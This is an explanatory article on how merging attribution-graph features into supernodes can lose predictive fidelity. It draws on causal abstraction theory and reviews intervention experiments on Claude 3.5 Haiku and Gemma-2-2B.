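# Measuring the fidelity lost when neural network circuit components are merged into groups

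## What is merged in a circuit, and what can be lost?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In each of its successive layers, attention heads move information between positions in the text, and a block of neurons called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which parts of the network produce a given behaviour, and how. They usually arrive at a circuit, a subgraph of the network's computation that should account for that behaviour. A circuit's units, called components, can be attention heads, neurons or learned features.

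Circuits often have hundreds or thousands of components, so researchers merge components into groups and study a smaller graph with one node per group. This grouped graph may predict the network's behaviour less accurately than the original graph. The added prediction error is called the merging error, and it is easy to confuse with errors that existed before the merge.

### Features and attribution graphs

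Many neurons make poor circuit components because they are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The usual workaround is to train an auxiliary model whose units, called learned features, come closer to representing one concept each. A sparse autoencoder learns these features by reconstructing the activations at some point in the network. A transcoder learns them by predicting an MLP's output from its input.

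Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^{\ell}$ is the network's internal state at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

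where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero, so that few features are active at once. Swapping each MLP for its prediction gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of test prompts. (The test used only prompts that the original got right with under 80% confidence, which makes it harder than average text.)

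To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the reconstruction errors back as fixed "error nodes" and freeze the attention patterns. The resulting model matches the original exactly on that prompt, and the direct effect of one feature on another becomes linear. This linearity lets them draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are active features, input tokens, error nodes and candidate output tokens. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has weight $a_s w_{s \to t}$, the source's activation times the strength of the linear path between them. A feature's total input is the sum of the weights of its incoming edges.

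These edges remain hypotheses about the original network until someone tests them by intervention. Ablation removes a component's contribution, typically by setting its activation to zero. Activation patching replaces the activation with another value. If that value comes from a run on a different input, the test is an interchange intervention. Zeroing features often changes the output too little to notice, so Ameisen and colleagues frequently set them to negative multiples of their original value.

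### Why merge at all

An unpruned attribution graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning removes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. With default settings, it removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, report that a trained reader can usually understand the overall picture in a graph within one to two hours, with validation taking longer. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, give one to two researcher-hours per graph, and Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, give about two hours per prompt. Both cite Lindsey and colleagues, so the three figures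 are not independent. Still, at that rate, the 1,000 graphs that Patel and colleagues annotated by machine would have taken a person roughly half a working year to a full one, which explains the interest in automation.

Researchers merge features partly to save reading time, and partly because learned features are often narrower than the concept a researcher cares about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", looked for a feature active on all twelve, and found none. If the model has a "say during" step, it is spread over several features, and a graph of single features would show it only in fragments. So a researcher merges these features into a supernode, a group of nodes treated as one. The nodes in the group are called its members.

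An example from the same work shows what the merge discards. On a prompt that asks for the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. For this prompt it matters only that the word starts with D, and all three features have positive edges to the same downstream nodes, so grouping them seems harmless. The edge from a source supernode $S$ to a target supernode $T$ is then

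$$E(S \to T) = \frac{\sum_{j \in T} e_j I_j}{\sum_{j \in T} e_j}, \qquad I_j = \sum_{k \in S} r_{kj}$$

where $r_{kj}$ is the normalised edge weight from source member $k$ to target member $j$, $I_j$ is the total that member $j$ receives from the source supernode, and $e_j$ is the share of its input that comes from outside its own supernode. In words, the formula adds up the influence of all source members and averages it over the target members.

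The averaging can lose information. Suppose a target supernode has two members with equal weight $e$, and the source supernode supplies 60% of one member's input and none of the other's. The merged edge is 0.3. Suppressing the source weakens the whole target somewhat in the grouped graph, but in the ungrouped graph it strongly weakens one member and doesn't affect the other. This difference may not matter if both members have the same downstream effect, but if their effects differ, the grouped graph can predict the wrong output.

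### One graph, two groupings

The most studied example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a model should complete with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues traced a version of it in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found a two-step path, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin, as well as a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. They grouped components into supernodes by hand. One member of the Texas supernode responds to law and government in Texas, which has little bearing on this prompt but could matter a good deal on another.

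Birardi and Paulo repeated the exercise on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The model gives "Austin" a probability of 0.301. Their attribution graph has 1,182 features, and their automatic method places 458 of them in eight supernodes: capital, state, Texas, Dallas, Austin, Say (capital), Say (Texas) and Say (Austin). The features in a "Say" supernode promote a word as output. A human annotation of the same prompt, published on the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, puts only 21 features in five supernodes (the paper's appendix counts 22).

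Both totals depend on the method as well as the prompt. Patel and colleagues used a different set of transcoders and much stricter pruning, and got a graph of 42 features for the same sentence. They also compared human annotations of 15 published graphs with a language model's groupings, which gives some idea of whether the Dallas numbers are typical.

| Grouping | Features grouped | Groups | Features per group | Source |
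|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, Dallas prompt | 21 | 5 | 4.2 | Birardi and Paulo |
| Automatic, Dallas prompt | 458 | 8 | 57 | Birardi and Paulo |
| Human, mean of 15 graphs | 33.7 | 6.6 | 4.9 | Patel and colleagues |
| Automatic, mean of the same 15 | 207.5 | 8.3 | 26.4 | Patel and colleagues |

The number of groups hardly changes, while the number of features per group varies by more than a factor of ten. When Patel and colleagues gave their method more features, most of the extra ones went into existing groups. Human annotators keep groups small by leaving out most of the graph. Automatic methods keep more of the graph, so they put more features in each group. A researcher who wants only about seven groups therefore has to either leave out more features or merge more of them together.

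### How groups form

Annotators group features into supernodes by hand, choosing ones that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges, depending on the claim they want to make. Ameisen and colleagues generally want the members of a supernode to promote each other and to push downstream nodes in the same direction. They tried clustering features by the transcoder's weights and by the graph's edges, but found no automatic method that covered all the groupings they needed.

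In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) cluster the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by their attribution profiles. A neuron's profile records how much each input token contributes to its activation and how much the neuron contributes to each candidate output. Two neurons count as similar only if both parts of their profiles agree, so neurons with opposite effects on the output mostly end up in different groups. The researcher chooses the number of groups in advance.

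To group the Dallas features automatically, Birardi and Paulo use a language model to write four or five probe sentences related to the original prompt, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin", and record where in each sentence a feature is most active. One feature peaks on "is", "the" and "as" across the probes, always just before "capital", so the rules label it Say (capital). In the Dallas prompt alone, it peaks on "is" and looks like a detector for that word. Features with the same role and the same name form a supernode, and features that behave inconsistently across probes are left out.

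Patel and colleagues use the simplest method. A language model describes each feature based on five example texts and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses, then sorts the descriptions into groups, starting with the 50 most influential features. This costs roughly 5 to 60 cents per graph. The method ignores each feature's layer and position and the edges between features, so two features with similar descriptions can be grouped together even if they act at different stages of the computation.

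All four approaches group components by some kind of similarity, not by whether the merged graph still makes the same predictions as the unmerged one.

### Three losses, three comparisons

Suppose a grouped graph predicts how suppressing the Texas supernode will change the network's output, and the prediction is wrong. The merge may have caused the error, but there are two other possible causes.

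**Pruning and replacement error.** The circuit may lack part of the network, partly because of pruning. On one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues cut the graph from 236 nodes to 55, and its completeness score (roughly, how much of the influence on important nodes the graph accounts for) fell from 0.87 to 0.70. The rest of the loss comes from the transcoder, which imitates the network imperfectly. When they perturbed both the original network and its transcoder-based replacement, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, where 1 would mean the same direction, and the mismatch grew over further layers. Comparing the ungrouped circuit with the whole network isolates the loss from both sources, because nothing has been merged yet.

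A **labelling error** occurs when a group's name misdescribes its members. Ameisen and colleagues concede that human interpretations of features are typically much too coarse. Even in arithmetic, they mistook a feature specific to adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 for a general "sum ends in 5" feature. Researchers can isolate this loss by holding the group fixed and testing only its description. Arora and colleagues do this by giving a second language model the description alone, asking it to predict the group's attribution scores, and correlating the predictions with the measured scores. Renaming a group doesn't change the numbers in the graph, so it can't repair a bad merge. A good description is also weak evidence of causation because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the network may not use a feature that is easy to describe.

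A failed intervention alone does not show which loss caused it. Birardi and Paulo tried to make Gemma name the founder of Oculus by amplifying 42 features from its "company" groups. The model favoured "Rift", the name of an Oculus product, and the founder's name never rose. They hypothesise that these groups encode the product rather than the company, which would be a labelling error. But the features may also have had conflicting effects that are hidden when they are merged into a single node. Distinguishing these explanations would require the ungrouped graph's prediction for amplifying the same 42 features.

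**Merging error.** That last comparison is the one that isolates the merge. For a prompt $x$ and an intervention $i$, let $N(x,i)$ be the network's output, $C(x,i)$ the ungrouped graph's prediction and $G(x,i)$ the grouped graph's prediction. With $d$ as some measure of distance between outputs,

$$\text{merging error} = \text{mean } d(G, N) - \text{mean } d(C, N)$$

over the same prompts and interventions. If the ungrouped graph is off by 0.10 on average and the grouped graph by 0.14, the merging error is 0.04, and quoting the 0.14 alone would blame the merge for errors it inherited. The difference can also come out near zero, or even negative, because errors happen to cancel, so it helps to measure the distance between $G$ and $C$ directly as well.

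Measuring the loss from merging requires a merged graph and an unmerged graph with the same components. The human Dallas annotation, which has five supernodes, should be compared with a graph of the same 21 features left unmerged. Comparing the supernodes with all 1,182 features would mix the effect of merging with the effect of leaving features out, which is probably much larger. The test also needs interventions or new prompts. Before pruning, the model underlying an attribution graph reproduces the output on the graph's own prompt by construction, so agreement on that prompt is not evidence that a grouping is sound.

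Published work on supernodes mostly does not compare the grouped graph with the ungrouped one. Ameisen and colleagues write that manual grouping "likely loses information", but they deliberately did not measure how well their simplified graphs suffice to explain the output. Birardi and Paulo test their supernodes by intervention, but they compare them with random features, high-influence features and the human annotation, not with the ungrouped graph. The unmeasured error may not always be large. A grouped graph summarizes each group with a single value, such as the sum of its members' activations, and the merging error is zero if everything downstream depends on the members only through that value.

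## When does a group of components act as a single variable?

The theory of causal abstraction gives an exact condition for when a summary of a group can replace the group's members. Researchers have applied it to weather patterns and human brains, but it suits neural networks better. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that anyone with access to a network can measure and change its low-level variables exactly, which nobody can do with the weather.

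### Intervening and summarising in either order

A structural causal model consists of variables, each with a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from other variables. A circuit fits this description, with its components' activations as the variables. An intervention replaces the mechanisms of chosen variables with constants. Choosing an input is also an intervention, since it sets the input variables.

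Let $L$ be the ungrouped circuit and $H$ the grouped graph. Write $L(i)$ for the values that all components take under an intervention $i$, and $H(j)$ for the values that all groups take under an intervention $j$. Three things connect the two models:

- A partition puts each component into exactly one group, or into a leftover set of components that the grouped graph ignores.
- An alignment map $\tau$, also called a state map, computes each group's summary from the values of its members.
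- An intervention map $\omega$ translates interventions on components into interventions on groups. If the summary of the group $\{a, b\}$ is the mean, then setting $a$ to 3 and $b$ to 1 becomes setting the group to 2.

The grouped graph is an exact abstraction of the circuit if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

$$\tau(L(i)) = H(\omega(i))$$

One computes the left side by intervening on the components, running the circuit and then summarising the result, and the right side by summarising the intervention and then running the grouped graph. Geiger and colleagues use the term constructive abstraction when both maps come from a partition, as they do here.

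Since $\tau$ returns a summary for every group, $H$ must match the circuit at the intermediate groups as well as at the output. Some interventions on the circuit have no counterpart in $H$. For example, setting $a$ while $b$ runs freely doesn't fix the mean, so it doesn't correspond to setting the group to any value. Exact abstractions also compose, so a researcher can merge in stages, and the final graph is exact if every stage is.

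### Dropping variables, merging variables, merging values

Geiger and colleagues show that every alignment between a detailed model and a simpler one breaks down into three operations. Marginalisation drops a variable and links its parents directly to its children. A variable merge replaces several variables with one, whose value is the tuple of their values. A value merge treats several values of one variable as the same value.

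A variable merge alone loses no information. If $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, the merged variable has the value $(1, 1)$, and any downstream mechanism can still use either entry. But the merge doesn't simplify much. Under the automatic grouping of the Dallas prompt, each supernode would hold an average of 57 numbers, one per feature. Making a node readable to a person requires a value merge, which replaces the tuple with a shorter summary. This can lose information because different member states get the same summary.

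Even with tuples, the merged graph can have a loop that the network doesn't have. Suppose a group has members in layers 1 and 3, and a component outside the group, in layer 2, lies on a path between them. Then the group both feeds that component and depends on it. Geiger and colleagues allow models with loops. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) excludes such groups by requiring that no path leave a group and come back to it. Methods that sort features by their descriptions and ignore layers, as Patel and colleagues' method does, don't prevent these loops.

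Some value merges are harmless or even helpful. Geiger and colleagues use the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. Merging crimson and scarlet into "red" loses no information about when the bird pecks, and "red caused the peck" is a better explanation than "crimson caused the peck", which wrongly suggests that the bird wouldn't have pecked at scarlet. Other value merges fail completely. If $X$ is 0 or 1 and $Y = X + 2$, then merging both values of $X$ makes it impossible to determine whether $Y$ is 2 or 3.

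Geiger and colleagues illustrate all three operations with a small network that returns the larger of two positive numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$. It has three hidden units,

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and its output is $\tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 + h_2 + h_3)$. First they drop $h_3$, which always equals $x_1 + x_2$. Then they merge $h_1$ and $h_2$ into a pair. Finally they reduce the pair to a single bit $g$, which is 1 if $x_1 \geq x_2$ and 0 otherwise. The output becomes $g x_1 + (1 - g) x_2$, which is easy to read: if the first number is larger, return it, and otherwise return the second.

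This simple model gives the right output for every input. Geiger and colleagues describe it as a constructive abstraction, but that only holds if nobody intervenes on the pair. With inputs 3 and 1, the pair is $(2, 0)$ and the output is 3. If we leave the inputs at 3 and 1 but set the pair to $(5, 0)$, the value it takes on inputs 6 and 1, the network's output rises to $\tfrac{1}{2}(5 + 0 + 4) = 4.5$. The bit is still 1, so the simple model still predicts 3. The prediction is wrong because the network uses how much larger the first number is, and the bit only records whether it is larger. A grouped graph can therefore predict the correct output for every input and still mispredict the effects of intervening on its groups.

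### A group with two members

In the smallest case of this problem, a group has two members, $a$ and $b$, and one reader (a downstream component that takes the members as input) computes $y = 2a - b$. Let the group summary be the mean. The states $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 0)$ both have a mean of 1, but the first gives $y = 1$ and the second gives $y = 4$. The grouped graph can make only one prediction for a mean of 1, so it must be wrong for at least one of these states. If it predicts the midpoint, 2.5, it is off by 1.5 for both.

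| State $(a, b)$ | Mean | Sum | $y = 2a - b$ | $y = a + b$ | $z = a - b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |

Every state with a mean of 1 has the form $(1 + t, 1 - t)$ and gives $y = 1 + 3t$, so the prediction error is unbounded unless $t is bounded. Using the sum instead of the mean doesn't help, because the sum is just twice the mean. Using $2a - b$ as the summary does help. The members can stay grouped, since only the choice of summary caused the error.

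If the reader computes $y = a + b$ instead, the sum is a safe summary, because all three states give $y = 2$. If a second reader computes $z = a - b$, however, the sum is no longer enough, because $z$ is 0, 2 and −2 on the three states while the sum is the same for all of them. Whether a summary is exact therefore depends on which readers the group has. Keeping both $a + b$ and $a - b$ would repair the graph, but those two numbers determine $a$ and $b$, so the merge would save nothing.

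These cases follow a simple rule when readers are linear. Let $x$ be the vector of the members' activations, $v \cdot x$ the summary and $w \cdot x$ the reader's input. If $w$ is a multiple of $v$, the reader's input is a multiple of the summary, so the merge is exact for that reader, even if the reader then applies a nonlinear function. Otherwise, there is a direction $d$ with $v \cdot d = 0$ and $w \cdot d \neq 0$, and moving the activations along $d$ changes the reader's input without changing the summary. When the reader's input is $2a - b$ and the summary is the mean, that direction is $(1, -1)$.

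With several readers, all their weight vectors must be multiples of the same $v$. In attribution graphs, where features' direct effects on each other are linear on the graph's own prompt, this can be checked by comparing the ratios of the members' connection strengths across readers. If $a$ connects to one reader with strength 2 and to another with strength 4, and $b$ connects to them with strengths 1 and 2, the ratio of $a$'s strength to $b$'s is 2:1 for both readers, so $2a + b$ works as a summary for both. A plain sum works only if, for each reader, all members connect with the same strength.

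The usual reasons for grouping features are weaker than this. The three "digital" features in Ameisen and colleagues' acronym example all have positive edges to the same downstream nodes. These edges agree in sign, but their ratios could still differ from node to node.

Whether a merge is exact also depends on which states can occur. Suppose the network gives $a$ and $b$ equal values on every input. Then $y = 2a - b$ equals their mean, and the grouped graph makes no mistakes on ordinary runs. A mistake appears when someone sets the members to $(2, 0)$ by hand. The same problem arises in the network that returns the larger number, where the hidden pair is linked to the inputs on ordinary runs and an intervention breaks that link.

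### The invariance condition

Xia and Bareinboim state the general requirement, which they call the abstract invariance condition. Take any two states $v$ and $v'$ of the components that have the same summaries, so that $\tau(v) = \tau(v')$. Let $f_C$ be the mechanisms of the members of a group $C$, and let $u$ be the background conditions, meaning everything that affects the components from outside the model. The condition holds if, for every group $C$ and every $u$,

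$$\tau_C(f_C(v, u)) = \tau_C(f_C(v', u))$$

Two states may share a summary only if they have the same effect on the summary of every group that depends on them. If their effects differ for even one of those groups, the condition fails, which is why adding $z = a - b$ invalidated a group that had previously met it.

The condition compares only the readers' summaries, so a lossy group upstream can still satisfy it if the description downstream is coarse enough. For example, if $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers, $a + b$ and $a - b$ are always both even or both odd, so a graph that records only whether $z$ is even can safely use the sum. Whether a group meets the condition therefore depends on how finely the rest of the graph is divided.

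Xia and Bareinboim give an example of a group that does not act as a single variable. A nutritionist adds up two types of cholesterol, HDL and LDL, and studies the effect of the total on heart disease. HDL lowers the rate of heart disease and LDL raises it, so the effect of raising the total depends on which type rises. In another example, 100 people vote on a law and the model keeps only the number of votes in favour. If the first voter alone decides whether the law passes, it can pass or fail with 60 votes in favour.

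They also note that people usually assume the condition when they apply abstractions, because the true mechanisms are rarely available to check. A neural network's mechanisms are available, but the network has far too many possible states to check them all, so in practice a check covers a sample of states and interventions.

### Members with the same causes, members with the same effects

A grouping that violates the invariance condition can still give correct ordinary predictions. Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, explain why with a chain $A \to B \to C$ in which some values of $B$ are merged. Unless the two mechanisms happen to be matched to each other, the simplified variables still form a chain with the right probabilities in only two cases. Either all the values merged together have the same effect on $C$, which is the invariance condition,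 or the proportions of the original values within each merged value don't depend on $A$.

Their example of the second way also has 100 voters, and a campaign that can run two advertisements. If the advertisements influence everyone in a group of voters equally, the group's total captures everything the advertisements did, and who cast which vote is noise. But this doesn't restrict how the votes affect the result. Even if one voter decides it, the total still gives correct odds on average, as long as the votes come about in the usual way. If somebody sets individual votes by hand, the mix of voters behind each total changes and the odds are wrong.

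The distinction between similar causes and similar effects matters for supernodes because only similarity of effects keeps predictions about interventions on a group accurate. Features that are always active together may still have different downstream effects, so the result of suppressing them can depend on how much each one changes. Birardi and Paulo's probe sentences mainly measure similarity of causes, whereas Arora and colleagues' attribution profiles cover both.

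### What a lossy group can still predict

Most readable summaries will violate the invariance condition to some extent, and Xia and Bareinboim work out what still holds when they do. Their running example has three insurance plans. Plans 1 and 3 lead to an approved claim with probability 0.9, and plan 2 with probability 0.1. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive, and a data scientist records only "cheap" or "expensive". The effect of choosing a cheap plan is then ambiguous, because the probability of approval is 0.9 under plan 1 and 0.1 under plan 2.

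Xia and Bareinboim interpret "set the plan to cheap" as a random draw from the cheap plans, in the proportions in which the company normally sells them. The first company sells plan 1 four times as often as plan 2, so a cheap plan from it leads to approval with probability $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. The second company sells plan 2 four times as often as plan 1, so the probability is 0.26. They call a model of this kind a projected abstraction, and prove that, under this interpretation of interventions, it gives the same probabilities as the detailed model for every observational, interventional and counterfactual question about the merged variables.

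This has two drawbacks. The first is that the predictions become averages. Suppose that, among the prompts on which the group $\{a, b\}$ has a mean of 1, three in four have the state $(1, 1)$ and the rest have $(2, 0)$. Then the predicted value of $y = 2a - b$ is 1.75, although every run produces either 1 or 4. An attribution graph is supposed to explain one prompt, so an average over prompts may not be what the researcher wants.

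Merging can also add edges to the graph. In the detailed insurance model, the company affects approval only through the plan. In the merged model, even when we know the plan is cheap, the company still gives information about which cheap plan it is, so the graph needs a new edge from the company directly to approval. In a circuit, a lossy group would need edges from its inputs directly to the components that read from it, which restores some of the complexity that merging removed.

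Two components that read from the same lossy group also stay linked through the information that the group's summary discards. Englberger and Dhami's matching rule for dropping whole variables allows deleting a variable and connecting its parents to its children only if it has at most one child.

Xia and Bareinboim tested whether the extra edges were needed, using coloured images of handwritten digits and reducing each image to one bit for light or dark. A model without the extra edge failed to learn the right answer. With the edge, the error fell as the data grew, and it was lower than for a model that used the full images. This is evidence that lossy variables can be useful if the graph accounts for the loss, though the test used image data rather than the internal components of a network.

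It is harder to decide which low-level state a high-level intervention should set. Xia and Bareinboim consider several options before settling on the random draw. They find it arbitrary or extreme to always use the same state, or to report the lowest or highest probability that any choice of state gives. They also reject the natural state, which the variable would have had without the intervention, because its summary may differ from the one the intervention requires and because nobody can observe it in most applications.

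In a neural network the second objection mostly disappears, since a researcher can run the network without the intervention and see what happens, but the first objection remains. Suppose the members are naturally at $(2, 0)$, with a mean of 1, and a researcher wants to raise the mean to 3. Multiplying both by three gives $(6, 0)$ and $y = 2a - b = 12$. Adding two to each gives $(4, 2)$ and $y = 6$. Setting both to 3 gives $(3, 3)$ and $y = 3$. All three are reasonable ways to "set the group to 3", but the grouped graph gives the same prediction for all of them. A claim about what happens when a lossy group changes is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how the members change.

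### Learning groups from shared parents and children

So far, someone has had to propose the groups before checking them. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the groups from measurements of the components, without a hypothesis about what the network computes. They reason that components with the same parents and children probably belong to the same step of the computation. They model each step as a factor, an unobserved variable between the components that feed it and those it feeds. If four components each influence the same five others, the component graph has 20 edges, while a graph with one factor in the middle has nine.

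Let $A$ be a table with $A_{ij} = 1$ if component $i$ directly influences component $j$. A factor graph splits this table in two, with $Q_{ik} = 1$ if component $i$ feeds factor $k$ and $R_{jk} = 1$ if factor $k$ feeds component $j$. Then

$$A_{ij} = 1 \iff Q_{ik} = 1 \text{ and } R_{jk} = 1 \text{ for some factor } k$$

The table's Boolean rank is the smallest number of factors that can reproduce it. The method assumes that this rank is well below the number of components.

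Saulus and colleagues prove that if a system has this structure, the graph of factors is an exact abstraction of the graph of components. Their intervention map also covers changes to a single component, which the partition approach can leave without a translation. Setting one component to a constant changes the mechanism of each factor it feeds, instead of fixing the factor's value. Calculating the result requires the component-level mechanisms, not just the factor graph.

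Recovering the factors from data takes further assumptions:

- The researcher knows the number of factors in advance.
- At least two components feed each factor.
- Each factor has anchors, meaning at least one component that feeds only this factor and at least one that receives input only from it.
- The components have no unmeasured common causes, and the statistical dependencies in the data match the connections in the graph (the second half of this is called faithfulness).

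Under these assumptions, the grouping is unique except for how the factors are numbered, but any one-to-one relabelling of a factor's values fits the data equally well. If the factors are linear functions of the components, only each factor's scale and zero point are undetermined. A component can belong to several groups, because the anchor assumption does not require every member of a group to be an anchor, as a partition would.

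The strongest assumption is that components influence each other only through factors, which amounts to assuming that summaries satisfying the invariance condition exist. Connections alone can't establish this. In the earlier example, $a$ and $b$ both feed $y = a + b$ and $z = a - b$, so the table of edges contains only ones and has Boolean rank 1. This suggests a single factor, but no single sum of $a$ and $b$ determines both $y$ and $z$. Fully connected networks have a similar problem, since every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. There the method depends on a user-set limit on the number of connections.

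In tests on synthetic systems with 16 to 128 components and known factors, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones, over 13 setups in which theory allows a perfect score. But randomly mixed versions of the factors also scored fairly high, at about 0.6 to 0.7 in the setups where Saulus and colleagues tested them, compared with 0.73 to 0.93 for the learned factors. The method recovers something real, but in the weakest setup its margin over the mixtures was small compared with the variation between graphs.

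They also trained five small networks, each with 96 hidden neurons, to decide whether a number is divisible by 6, and fitted three factors to the neurons. On a measure that picks up nonlinear dependence, the factors scored 0.72 on average against relevant concepts, such as divisibility by 2 and by 3, and 0.07 against irrelevant ones, such as divisibility by 7. One factor had a correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2, but the match for divisibility by 3 was much weaker. Saulus and colleagues point out that a weak match may mean that the network solves the task another way. These scores only measure what the factors correlate with. Saulus and colleagues leave to future work the steering experiments that would test whether setting a factor changes the network's output as the factor graph predicts.

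## What does changing a whole group at once show?

Researchers can't check the invariance condition for every state of a group, so they usually test a supernode with a simpler method called a joint intervention. They change all of its members in the same forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) and check whether the output changes as the graph suggests. This can show that the group matters for an answer, and sometimes that it promotes a particular answer. It is much weaker evidence that a single number can stand for the group, because most joint interventions change all members in proportion.

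### How to change a group

To suppress the Texas supernode on the Dallas prompt, a researcher runs the network unchanged and records each member's activation, then runs it again with new values for those activations. The new values can be zeros (ablation), the old values multiplied by the same factor (scaling) or values from another input (a swap).

Researchers also have to decide where the change enters the network. For a neuron this is obvious, but a cross-layer transcoder feature writes to many layers, and members of one supernode can start at different layers. Ameisen and colleagues point out that changing a feature's contribution at one layer would test only part of an edge, since an edge sums contributions to several layers. Adding the change at every layer during the run may count some of the effect twice, because later MLPs already react to the earlier changes.

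Their solution is constrained patching. The researcher picks a range of layers and holds the MLP outputs in that range at their original values, except for the intended change. If $y^{\ell}$ is the original MLP output at layer $\ell$, $a_i$ is the activation of member $i$, and $u_i^{\ell}$ is what that member writes to layer $\ell$ per unit of activation, then scaling the group $S$ by a factor $m$ gives

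$$y^{\ell}_{\text{new}} = y^{\ell} + (m-1)\sum_{i \in S} a_i\, u_i^{\ell}$$

for each layer in the range. After the last layer of the range, the network runs normally. Features beyond the range can therefore respond to the intervention, while features inside it can't.

The choice of range therefore matters. On the acronym prompt, the "Analytics" features act mainly through groups in layer 13 and later, such as "say DA_". If the range covers those groups too, they keep their original activations and the effect of the intervention shrinks.

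Finally, the researcher can freeze the attention patterns or let the network recompute them. Ameisen and colleagues freeze them, which matches the attribution graph but hides any effect that works by changing where the model attends. Birardi and Paulo let the network recompute them, which is closer to how it behaves. But when a prediction fails, the cause may be an attention effect that neither the grouped nor the ungrouped graph includes.

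### Suppressing supernodes

Ameisen and colleagues usually use $m = -1$, then add up the activations in every other supernode and report each total as a fraction of its original value. On the acronym prompt, suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakens "say DA_", as expected from the graph. On a prompt about which sport Michael Jordan plays, suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" or the "sport" supernode strongly affects the answer "basketball" but has less effect on the other supernode, which supports the graph's depiction of the two as acting in parallel.

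The results for 36 + 59 are more mixed. Suppressing the features for a final digit of 6 makes Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stays the same, and the ones digit is what 9 + 9 would give. Suppressing the features for a final digit of 9 should then give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answers 91. The graph correctly predicts which pathway will change, but not always what the new answer will be.

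Ameisen and colleagues describe this validation as very coarse. They mostly check whether effects go in the right direction, and they try several layer ranges and use the one with the largest effect. Choosing the largest effect is reasonable for finding out whether a group can affect the output at all, but it overstates the typical effect. Their more quantitative check used single features. Across pairs of features, the influence computed from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the upstream feature. This supports the ungrouped graph reasonably well, but it doesn't test the supernodes.

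### Swapping one answer for another

Birardi and Paulo ran a much larger set of experiments, with 44,596 interventions on Gemma-2-2B. (*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, the conference abstract of the same work, gives 45,596.) In each one, they try to replace the answer to one prompt with the answer to another. For example, to turn Indianapolis into Saint Paul, they suppress the Indiana groups with a multiplier of −2 and amplify the Minnesota groups with a default multiplier of 20.

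Each prompt involves three concepts, such as a city, its state and the state's capital. Birardi and Paulo tried all seven combinations of one, two or three concepts. A swap succeeds if the short text the model then generates contains the target answer or, in some cases, just one distinctive word of it.

They compared the supernodes with two kinds of control:

- **Matched for size and layer.** A random set with the same number of features in each layer, drawn from outside all the relevant supernodes.
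- **Matched for influence.** The most influential features in the graph, added in order until their total influence equals that of the supernodes.

| Domain | Pairs | Supernodes | Matched for size and layer | Matched for influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
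| Painters' first names | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The supernodes clearly have an effect that the controls don't, at least in the first three domains. For painters, the influence-matched run covers only 56 pairs. The supernodes succeed on 16.1% of them and the control on 7.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). The conference abstract's claim that supernodes have the predicted steering behaviour in all four domains is therefore too strong.

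A pair counts toward the 72.8% if any of the seven combinations works at the default amplification strength or, failing that, at another strength found by search. The best single combination, state plus capital, succeeds on 43.6% of pairs, and using all three concepts succeeds on about 31%. The search matters less than the choice of combination, since picking the best of the seven for each pair at the default strength already gives 69.8% and the search adds three points.

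Instead of seven attempts, the random control got the best of three random sets and the influence control got one set, both with the search over strengths. A fairer comparison gives the supernodes and the random sets one attempt each, using all three concepts at the default strength. On US capitals this gives 31.4% for the supernodes and 4.6% for random sets, still a large gap.

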